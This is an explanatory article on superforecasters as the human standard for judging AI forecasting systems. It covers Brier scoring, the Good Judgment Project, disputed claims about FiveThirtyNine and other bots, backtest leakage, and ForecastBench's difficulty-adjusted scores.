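# Matching superforecasters as a threshold for AI forecasting

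## What is a superforecaster, and why is AI measured against one?

A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of assigning unusually accurate probabilities to future events, such as elections, wars or interest-rate decisions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the name to the top performers in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. Their accuracy has since become the human standard for AI forecasting, so developers who want to show that a system predicts well try to show that it matches superforecasters.

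The tournaments grew out of an older worry about experts. In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about almost everything, and he began collecting predictions from them that events could prove right or wrong. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the specialists did barely better than random guessing, a result Tetlock published in 2005. Harford sees the same reason to test AI this way, because experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves, and a question that nobody can answer yet tests the judgment behind the justification.

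### The tournament and its scoring

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which paid five university-based teams to find the best way to collect probabilities from large groups of people and combine them into one forecast. All the teams answered the same questions, several hundred over four years, on subjects from regime change to the spread of disease. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Each team submitted a new probability for each question every day until the event happened or the deadline passed (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*). IARPA averaged the daily scores within each question and then across questions, so that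 a long-running question counted no more than a short one.

The measure was the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The average of these squares over all questions is the forecaster's Brier score. Zero is perfect, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, answer three questions:

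| Question | Outcome | Ann | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the finance minister still hold office in June? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Will the country leave the currency union this year? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Will the governing party win the election? | No | 60% | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.137 | | 0.113 |

Ann came closer on two of the three questions, but Ben has the better score because squaring the errors gives extra weight to large misses. If Ann had skipped the election question, her score would be 0.025, and she would look more than four times as accurate as Ben without having changed any of her forecasts.

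A Brier score therefore means little until one knows which questions produced it. Merkle and Hartman separate out a part of the score that reflects how uncertain the events were and owes nothing to the forecaster. ACE itself supplied a good example. In September 2011 it asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian or more in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and drifted downwards. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. According to Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, trained teams finished that question with a score of 0.72, far worse than a coin-flipper's and worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. (The paper prints scores on an older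 scale that runs from 0 to 2; halving them gives the values on the scale defined above.)

No one knows the best possible score on a given set of questions, because some events are close to chance until they happen. An AI system's score of 0.10 could therefore be excellent or poor. To interpret it, researchers can compare it with skilled people's scores, either on the same questions or on different ones with a statistical correction for difficulty.

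### How the project chose its superforecasters

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the five teams, the Good Judgment Project. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and asked them to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first season began with 2,246 people, randomly assigned to twelve conditions that combined three levels of training with four ways of working. The project paid $150 to those who answered enough questions, regardless of accuracy.

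After the first season, the project took the five best performers from each condition, sixty people in all, and put them in five teams of twelve for the second season. It describes them as the top 2%, though sixty out of 2,246 is nearer 3%, and it selected the top 2% again after each later season. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, stress how simple the rule was. People were selected solely on their rank at the end of the season, after about nine months and more than a hundred questions, regardless of subject expertise. The ranking used Brier scores for people who stated probabilities and earnings for those who traded in the project's prediction markets.

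Good Judgment, the company that came out of the project, uses a looser rule. It sells its superforecasters' predictions to clients and has registered the word as a trademark. Its page *Who are the Superforecasters?* puts their number at nearly 200 and says that strong performers on its public site, Good Judgment Open, can qualify to join them. A commenter quotes the conditions in a thread on a prediction site, Bayesian's *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*. Candidates must forecast on at least 100 questions on the public site, pass a yearly selection that weighs average accuracy most heavily but also considers collegiality and the quality of written comments, and then complete three months' probation. Today's superforecasters therefore include both people who met a purely numerical cutoff and people whom the company hired on a similar record.

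### Is the skill real?

The second season gave the first proper test, because the superforecasters now faced new questions. Mellers and colleagues compared average scores at different points in a question's life, shown here on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Group, second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
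| Ordinary team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Participants chose which questions to answer, which could distort these raw averages, so the paper also standardised scores within each question. The superforecasters still led every other group by a wide margin on the standardised scores.

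If the sixty had merely been lucky in the first season, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of that. Individuals were less stable than the group. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports from Tetlock's book that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.65. That is high for human performance on such a noisy task, but it also means luck helped some people into the top group.

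The test is a weak measure of talent because the project moved its best forecasters into elite teams just as it began to track their progress, so the second-season results cannot separate their existing ability from the effect of the new environment. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The project's own 2015 account, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, describes them as "partly discovered and partly created". Its companion paper, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that the best forecasters were better at inductive reasoning, knew more about politics, were more open-minded and revised their forecasts more often.

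The evidence is cleaner for training and teamwork, because the project assigned both at random. A module of about 45 minutes taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. It improved accuracy throughout both seasons. People in teams were more accurate than people working alone, and in the first season those who worked alone but could see the crowd's forecasts fell in between. Kokotajlo puts the teams' average advantage at 23%, and *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that teams had an advantage in all four years. The paper also reports that rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest 10% made their scores significantly worse, so the difference between, say, 63% and 60% carried information.

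The project won ACE easily. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year and funded this one for two more. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute the win partly to elite teams, but also to training, the incentives of teams and markets, and the algorithms that merged thousands of forecasts into one.

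### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they outperformed professional intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified information. David Ignatius published it in the Washington Post in November 2013. By April 2014, The Washington Times (2014) was repeating NPR's version, in which the top 1% of ordinary participants had beaten people with such access by that margin.

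The documented comparison is narrower. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of Good Judgment, trace it to a study by the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. The study covered 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, so most of them were still open when Ignatius wrote. It compared the Good Judgment Project's most accurate algorithm with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where officials with access to a classified network traded in points and the price of a contract served as the probability of the event. The algorithm's error was 34.7% lower than the market's. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market drew an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people in total.

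That algorithm drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, gave more weight to people with better records, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

The sharpest criticism comes from the research consultancy Arb. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) objects that the study compared a market with a weighted poll, and that such polls tend to beat thinly traded markets regardless of who takes part. In like-for-like comparisons, the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse. Goldstein's group had also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, though they replied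 that several others came within 2% of it.

The analysts' side of the comparison is also open to doubt. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, count only several hundred regular participants in the market. A reply to them, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), points out that these were volunteers who liked making numerical forecasts and may have been better at it than their colleagues, which would make the amateurs' win more impressive. A commenter on Arb's post noted a bias in the other direction, which is that analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialties, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa guessing at the price of the rouble.

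Good Judgment's best reply is indirect. The following year, it ran a prediction market for superforecasters only and found no statistically significant difference between that market and the same algorithm. Combining comparisons from two different years gives suggestive evidence at most, and the company has an interest in the answer. The study does support the more modest but still remarkable claim that the well-combined forecasts of volunteers without secret information were more accurate than a market of officials who had it. It gives no reason to assume that an AI system that matches superforecasters has overtaken the experts in a field.

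### Which humans, and how many?

"Human-level forecasting" can refer to different standards. The most literal is a single superforecaster working alone. ForecastBench, the main public benchmark for AI forecasting, instead uses the superforecaster median, which is the middle value of several superforecasters' probabilities on each question. Other comparisons use the combined forecast of whoever chose to answer on a public platform, or the price on a prediction market. The platform Metaculus tests AI systems against its Pros, whom it hires for their forecasting record. Good Judgment's superforecasters are a different group, also selected for their performance.

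An AI system could beat a public crowd and still be far behind superforecasters. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's rough ranking from ACE, in which ordinary teams beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15% to 30%. The ranking may not hold for today's larger markets, where many more people trade with real money.

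A group's median is hard to beat because people make different mistakes. Suppose three forecasters predict three events, all of which happen. Each forecaster says 80% for two events and 30% for the third, but the 30% falls on a different event for each forecaster. Each has a Brier score of 0.19. The median is 80% on all three events and scores 0.04. On any single question, about half the group will be closer to the truth than the median, but that half usually changes from question to question, so few members beat the median over many questions. The benefit shrinks when forecasters make the same mistakes. If all three had said 30% for the same event, the median would also have scored 0.19.

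When the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced results comparing individual language models with the superforecaster median, a reader objected that it was unfair to compare one forecaster with a crowd. The reader argued that one model should be compared with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

The complaint is right about individual ability, and figures from ACE suggest how much this matters. Doug Lorch, the most accurate superforecaster of the second season, scored 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, and by Kokotajlo's reckoning the project's combined forecasts did at least as well as the best individuals. According to Good Judgment's own history, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season*, the simple median of the superforecasters was almost indistinguishable from the project's best algorithm. The complaint matters less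 to someone deciding whose forecast to use. Good Judgment's clients buy a group forecast, and a developer can combine several models or several runs of one, although copies of the same model are likely to share many of their errors. But a single model that matches the median has probably matched the strongest individuals in the group, and one that falls slightly short may already be more accurate than most individual superforecasters.

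## Was FiveThirtyNine a superhuman forecaster in 2024?

On 8 September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that works on risks from AI, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine and described it as superhuman. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) was a response to the political forecaster Nate Silver, who had said such systems were 15 or 20 years away. It reported that the bot was about as accurate on past events as the combined forecast of the crowd on Metaculus. Such crowds beat almost every individual, and the paper concluded that "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine".

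FiveThirtyNine was compared with whoever had chosen to answer on Metaculus, not with superforecasters. Lu (2025) later tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. The models' Brier scores appeared to beat the crowd's, but the models were significantly less accurate than a group of expert forecasters. Press coverage blurred the distinction between the crowd and experts. The Decoder's *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts* called the Metaculus crowd experts, and quoted the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as expecting AI to "soon automate most prediction markets".

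The evidence turned out to be too weak even for the claim about crowds.

### The bot and its test

FiveThirtyNine was OpenAI's model GPT-4o with a long prompt, a search tool and no extra training. Given a question, such as whether China would invade Taiwan by 2030, it wrote search queries, collected news and opinion articles and summarised the facts in them. The prompt instructed it to behave like an AI that is superhuman at forecasting, list reasons for and against the event and weigh each one. It then had to allow for the news media's tendency to favour negative and sensational stories, choose a tentative probability, check it and give a final figure.

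Waiting for new events takes months, so the team ran a backtest, a test on questions whose answers are already known. They used 177 Metaculus questions that resolved after October 2023, the stated end of GPT-4o's training data, and limited the search tool to articles published before a set date. One question was whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. The bot's accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4 points), and the crowd's was 87.0%.

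Accuracy usually means the share of questions on which a forecaster gave more than 50% to what happened. Phan and colleagues do not define it in the announcement, but by that definition the bot's lead is about one question out of 177. Accuracy also gives no more credit for a correct 99% than for a correct 51%, so the Brier score is more informative. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, gives the Brier scores from the Center's technical report. The bot scored 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after the team rescaled its probabilities.

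The method is called Platt scaling. It turns a probability *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies the result by a factor, sometimes adds a constant, and converts it back. With a factor of 1.73 and no constant, 70% becomes 81% and 90% becomes 98%. This helps a forecaster who is too cautious. Moving from 70% to 81%, for example, improves the expected Brier score if events of that kind happen more than about 76% of the time. Human crowds can be too cautious as well, and the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm also pushed crowd forecasts towards 0 or 1, but the Center's team left the crowd's forecasts as they were. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* proposes checking whether the bot would still win if the crowd's forecasts were adjusted the same way.

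The sample was also too small to show whether the bot or the crowd was more accurate. With 177 independent questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 87% is about 2.5 percentage points, more than three times the gap between them. Comparing the two on the same questions removes some of that noise, but commenters on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the announcement, complained that the team had not published even a basic significance test.

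### How the answer can leak into a backtest

A backtest is only fair if the system cannot see anything from after the forecast date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how easily a date-restricted search can leak later information. The Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. A search for its name, restricted to January to September of that year, returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize. A bot asked to forecast, as of September 2024, whether the group would win could find that page, answer 99% and get an almost perfect score without forecasting anything.

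Web pages often contain information newer than their listed date because publishers update articles without changing the date, and because sidebars and comments show later material. One critic of FiveThirtyNine searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of the Center's example, and limited the results to before October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024.

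One of the bot's developers replied that they had been stricter about leakage than the critics assumed. Paleka and colleagues confirm that the system had a filter to discard articles that obviously contained later information, but they consider it imperfect because some articles get through. Even when the filter works, it can inflate the bot's score, because a discarded article may have pointed to the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, whereas the bot in the backtest gets neither.

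Even a perfect filter would not change how search engines rank results, and they rank old pages using what has become important since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only results from before 2020, they got pages about US politics, although the date gained that association only in January 2021. Similarly, old articles that correctly predicted a war may now rank above ones that dismissed the possibility.

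Another problem was that GPT-4o may have learned the answers to some questions in training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reports that it seemed to know of an earthquake in November 2023, after its supposed cut-off. Danny Halawi, who had led another AI forecasting paper that year, found that it knew Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October, which was the subject of a Metaculus question in the data. When Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o in the prompt that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the date of Joe Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023. They add that it could have guessed, since by October the press had already discussed a visit.

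None of this shows how much leakage raised FiveThirtyNine's score. Halawi produced more damaging evidence by running the Center's code on 324 questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The bot therefore trailed the crowd by 0.054, almost as much as it beat a forecaster who always says 50%. These questions were evidently harder than the original 177, since the crowd did worse on them too. Halawi used the Center's own search system, so any leakage through search would have helped the bot. He published the result informally, in a thread on X, and it deserved a proper replication. His test is still better evidence than the original because it largely removed the problem of the training cut-off.

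Some of the bot's individual forecasts were also odd. Astral Codex Ten asked it whether Próspera, a small charter city in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 inhabitants in 2027, and it answered 35%. It also gave 35% for 100,000 inhabitants in 2028. Phan and colleagues had acknowledged that the bot's probabilities were not always consistent and that it did poorly on very recent events. A live test could have measured its average accuracy, which a few hand-picked failures cannot establish, and Metaculus offered to pay the running costs if the Center entered the bot in its tournament.

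### What "superhuman" meant

The Center's website introduced FiveThirtyNine as "a superhuman AI forecasting bot" and concluded that it was superhuman because crowds are. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum called it "an AI forecasting bot" and said, more vaguely, that it "is in a similar sense" superhuman, with a pointer to the limitations. Both versions reported the same test and figures.

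In both versions, Phan and colleagues defend the word "superhuman" by saying they mean roughly crowd-level accuracy, not superiority in every respect. They compare this with academics who call image classifiers superhuman on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, even though specially altered images can fool the classifiers. The comparison is reasonable, since a narrow claim can be true of a system with strange weaknesses, but it assumes that the narrow result is sound, which was the point in dispute.

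FutureSearch would call a system superhuman only if it consistently beat the crowd on many randomly selected questions from a good platform, and human-level if it merely equaled the crowd. By this definition, FiveThirtyNine would not have been superhuman even if every reported number had been right. A commenter objected that the bar was unfairly high because the crowd already outperforms nearly everyone. The reply was that a few skilled enthusiasts perform at about the crowd's level, so a system could clear a much lower bar without exceeding the best humans. Another commenter suggested that the Metaculus crowd owes some of its lead to giving recent forecasts more weight. If so, an AI system with fresh news could match the crowd partly by being up to date, without better judgment than the people in it.

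### Three other papers from 2024

FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, had a reason to find fault with the Center's paper. It disclosed that its work would become largely obsolete if a language model with simple prompts could forecast at a superhuman level. It also withdrew one criticism of the paper after readers pointed out a misreading. Most of its remaining objections rest on numbers that anyone can check in the papers.

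*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, whose authors include Tetlock, took the median forecast of twelve language models on 31 questions and reported that its accuracy was statistically no different from a human crowd's. Nine of the twelve models had no internet access, so the median usually missed recent news. The larger flaw was that the paper counted forecasts as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by up to 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25, would also have counted as equivalent.

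FutureSearch considers Halawi's paper, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by far the best of the four. The paper's system searched for news, and the team trained it on examples of its own successful reasoning. It scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, a gap that FutureSearch calls large because the paper treats a difference of 0.02 as a large margin. The system beat the crowd only when it could choose which questions to answer and when. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) relays the team's defence that people on forecasting sites also pick the questions they feel sure about. That is a fair point about individuals, but a score on selected questions doesn't measure performance on the full set.

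*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* used Manifold, a prediction site that FutureSearch considers a weaker standard than Metaculus. The researchers collected the human forecasts on 15 April 2024 and ran their system at an unspecified later date. They relied on Google's date filter to hide what happened in between. In the sample of reasoning that FutureSearch examined, the system had invented the historical rates behind its forecast.

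FutureSearch concluded that AI systems could already beat average and even experienced forecasters, but were very unlikely to be close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users.

### The AIA Forecaster

In November 2025 a team at the investment firm Bridgewater published *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which reports a much stronger backtest, this time directly against superforecasters. The system makes ten separate forecasts for each question, each with its own news searches. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the ten forecasts and runs further searches to resolve them. It replaces their simple average only when it has high confidence in the change. The system then applies Platt scaling with a factor of √3, which the team took from earlier research to avoid tuning it to the test.

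The Brier scores were as follows:

| Question set | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecaster median | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ForecastBench set | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | |
| ForecastBench, August 2025 snapshot | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | |
| Market questions in the original set | 76 | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| Bridgewater's set from busy prediction markets | 1,610 | 0.1258 | | 0.1106 |

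Alur and colleagues call the system statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It scored slightly better than them on both full ForecastBench sets and slightly worse on the market questions, where it could see the market price. Without the price, its score on those questions was about 0.085. The two full sets are an original and an updated snapshot of the same benchmark, so they probably should not count as independent confirmations. The human median also came from a fairly small group, with eight superforecasters per question on average and sometimes only three.

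As with FiveThirtyNine, the lead appeared only after rescaling. On the original set, the plain average of the ten forecasts scored 0.1140 and the supervisor's version 0.1125, both slightly worse than the superforecasters. But Alur and colleagues also rescaled the superforecasters' probabilities, which the Center's team had not done, and their system stayed ahead even with the factor that gave the superforecasters their best score.

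They also measured leakage by having a language model check the search results for later information, and they audited 502 of its verdicts by hand. They estimated that 1.65% of search results contained such information. When they assumed a forecast of 50% on every question with at least five warnings, the score of a simpler version of the system worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. Obvious leaks therefore do not seem to explain the result. The check would not catch bias from search rankings, though, because a biased selection can consist entirely of articles that contain no later information. *AI forecasting in 2026* says the report has done the best job so far of supporting a claim of parity with superforecasters, but does not accept backtests as conclusive. Metaculus has some stake in that view, since it runs live tournaments.

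Alur and colleagues did run a live test, on prediction markets that were still open in August 2025. On the 64 that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111, a difference too small to distinguish from chance on so few questions. Without search the system scored 0.3609, much worse than answering 50% every time, so access to news was essential. All 64 markets closed within eleven days of the first forecasts, so they are a poor guide to performance on longer-range questions. No superforecasters answered the same questions.

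## How does ForecastBench compare AI systems with superforecasters?

ForecastBench avoids the leakage problem of backtests by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The Forecasting Research Institute has run it since 2024, and Tetlock co-authored the paper that introduced it, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). The comparison with superforecasters depends on a statistical correction, because they answered one set of questions in July 2024 and most of the AI systems on the leaderboard have answered only later ones.

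### What happens in a round

Every two weeks, ForecastBench's software draws 500 new questions, half of them market questions and half dataset questions. Market questions come from the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold and the forecasting platforms Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from July 2024 asked whether a politician in a G20 country would claim, before 2025, to have lost a major election because of a deepfake. The software creates dataset questions by filling in templates from regularly updated sources such as share prices, economic statistics and conflict records. One from the same month asked whether the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on a given future date than on the day forecasts were due. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and one for each future date in a dataset question, which can have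 up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

Historical records help a lot with dataset questions. One of the Abbeville dates was in January, and anyone who knows the local climate could put the chance that it would be warmer than the July date close to zero. Forecasters can't settle the deepfake question in the same way by looking at a table of past values. But the two types overlap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, points out that recent market questions asked whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The benchmark averages each type separately and weights the two averages equally in the overall score.

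The software builds each question set ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people when a human round is planned. It also records the current market price or data value, known as the freeze value. This was 29% for the deepfake question (the Metaculus crowd's forecast on 12 July) and 17.95°C for the Abbeville question. AI developers receive the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so they have little time to game the test.

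The results go to three leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | What an entry may use | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The model as released, without tools or market prices | Both question types |
| Tournament | Market prices, search, extra training, several models combined | Both question types |
| Preliminary | As in the tournament | Dataset questions only |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, an entry appears on the preliminary board once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, and moves to the tournament board after 50 days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March, but only one did by mid-April. Because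 early positions can change, claims that AI has matched superforecasters at forecasting in general have to rest on the tournament board.

### The human round of July 2024

The institute recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each of them 20 random questions from a set of 200. They worked alone for about the first half, then moved to a group stage where they could read each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss each question and answer questions beyond their own 20. The preprint, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), reports base pay of $1,000, with bonuses for individual accuracy.

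The organisers assigned 20 questions to each of the 39 superforecasters, which would produce only about four forecasts per question. The actual average was eight, so the superforecasters must have volunteered roughly as many answers as they were assigned. Their median forecast on each question became the human benchmark.

The organisers also recruited 500 members of the public, who each spent about an hour on 20 questions, and took the median of about 49 answers per question. The models answered the same 200 questions. Karger and colleagues report these Brier scores:

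| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown freeze values | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown freeze values | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model both with and without the crowd's forecasts. It was more accurate than the public on dataset questions but less accurate overall because it did worse on market questions, even when it could see the market price. Also giving it news articles made its score slightly worse, at 0.127. The superforecasters' lead over both the public and the best model was statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, the paper's test treats all questions as independent, which overstates the certainty if, for example, several questions depend on the same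 war or stock market.

The market column in these first results needs careful reading because many of the questions were still open. For those, the benchmark measured how far a forecast was from the crowd's latest forecast instead of from the outcome. This was a sensible stopgap, since crowds usually move towards the right answer as a deadline approaches, but it rewarded people and models partly for agreeing with later opinion.

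The first version of ForecastBench also included questions about pairs of events, such as whether both would happen or only one. The superforecasters weren't asked these questions, so the researchers estimated their answers by multiplying their probabilities for the individual events, as if the events were independent. This should have put the superforecasters at a disadvantage when the events were related. With the pairs included, the superforecasters still did better than the best model, GPT-4o, scoring 0.076 to its 0.130.

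### Correcting for difficulty

A plain Brier score was enough in 2024, when everyone answered the same questions, but it is not enough now. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance on a sample of ForecastBench questions.

The institute's solution is a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For dataset questions it estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model, which splits every score into two parts and a remainder:

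*Brier score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + dⱼ + error*

Here *aᵢ* is the forecaster's general level of error and *dⱼ* is the difficulty of the question. The software finds the *a* and *d* values that best fit all the recorded scores. It then subtracts *dⱼ* from the forecaster's score on each question, averages the results, and adds back the average difficulty of the whole pool, which puts the result back on the usual Brier scale.

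The estimate works only because some forecasters take part in more than one round. Suppose the superforecasters score 0.08 in 2024 and an older model scores 0.12 on the same questions, where lower is better. In a later round, the older model scores 0.20 and a new model scores 0.15. If the older model's skill hasn't changed, the later questions must be harder by 0.08. The new model would then have scored about 0.07 on the 2024 questions, slightly better than the superforecasters, although its raw score is nearly twice theirs.

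But the older model may have become worse because its knowledge is out of date. If this explains 0.03 of the rise in its score, the later questions are harder by only 0.05, and the new model's corrected score is 0.10, clearly behind the superforecasters. The institute limits this error by excluding models from the difficulty estimates more than a year after their training data ends. The correction then has to rely on a chain of models, each of which answered some of the same questions as the next. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, for instance, shared no questions with the superforecasters.

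The difficulty of a market question on the tournament board is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so these questions don't need the chain above. If the price was 40% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.36. A forecaster who said 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and an adjusted score of −0.11 before the pool average is added back. A negative number at this stage means the forecaster did better than the market.

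The superforecasters' own market score shows the whole calculation. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, worked it out from the 57 market questions in the human round that had resolved by August 2026:

1. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.0830.
2. The market's average Brier score on the same questions was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.
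3. The average difficulty of all market questions in the pool was 0.0769, which gives −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596.
4. The benchmark turns this into its published scale, the Brier Index, by taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. The result is about 75.6, the same as the figure on the leaderboard.

Those 57 market questions count for as much in the superforecasters' overall score as 521 dataset results (a single dataset question produces several results on different dates). A few surprising outcomes among the 57 could therefore noticeably change the score AI systems are compared against.

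### Reading the Brier Index

The institute adopted the Brier Index in March 2026 because few people can interpret a squared probability. A score of 100 is perfect, 50 is what a forecaster gets by always saying 50%, and 0 means complete certainty in the wrong answer every time. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, likens an index of 70.6 to a forecaster who says 70.6% for every event that happens and 29.4% for every event that does not. The index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly, since someone who said 51% for everything that happened and 49% for everything that did not would be on the right side every time but score only 51.

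The square root has a small theoretical drawback. On a single question, a forecaster would maximize their expected index by answering 0% or 100%, however unsure they were, whereas the Brier score rewards an honest probability. Kučinskas and colleagues had stated otherwise, but withdrew the statement after readers pointed this out. The incentive to exaggerate almost disappears with ten independent questions, and the benchmark averages over hundreds before taking the root, so the order of the leaderboard is unaffected.

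The superforecasters' index can change even though their forecasts don't. Their market score was 80.3 in April 2026 and 75.6 in August. Dominus traces the fall to the average difficulty in step 3, which rose by about 37% as harder market questions resolved and joined the pool. The −0.0173 stayed the same. Everyone's score gets the same addition on a given day, so that day's ranking is still valid, but the drop does not indicate a decline in human accuracy.

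The changing average also affects how large a lead appears. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters' (0.059 compared with 0.039). Adding August's average to the same two adjusted scores gives roughly 0.079 and 0.060, which makes the AI system's error only about a third larger.

The correction also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone, which Dominus found is not quite true. When the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit, so forecasters do better relative to the market on questions where its error is largest. This could favour anyone who happened to get many such questions. For the superforecasters, the effects nearly cancel out, and allowing for them changes the adjusted score by only 0.0006.

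### What does copying the market price score?

Entries on the tournament board can use the market price, and some models do little more than repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Its forecasts matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and differed from it by a median of half a percentage point. At the time, GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

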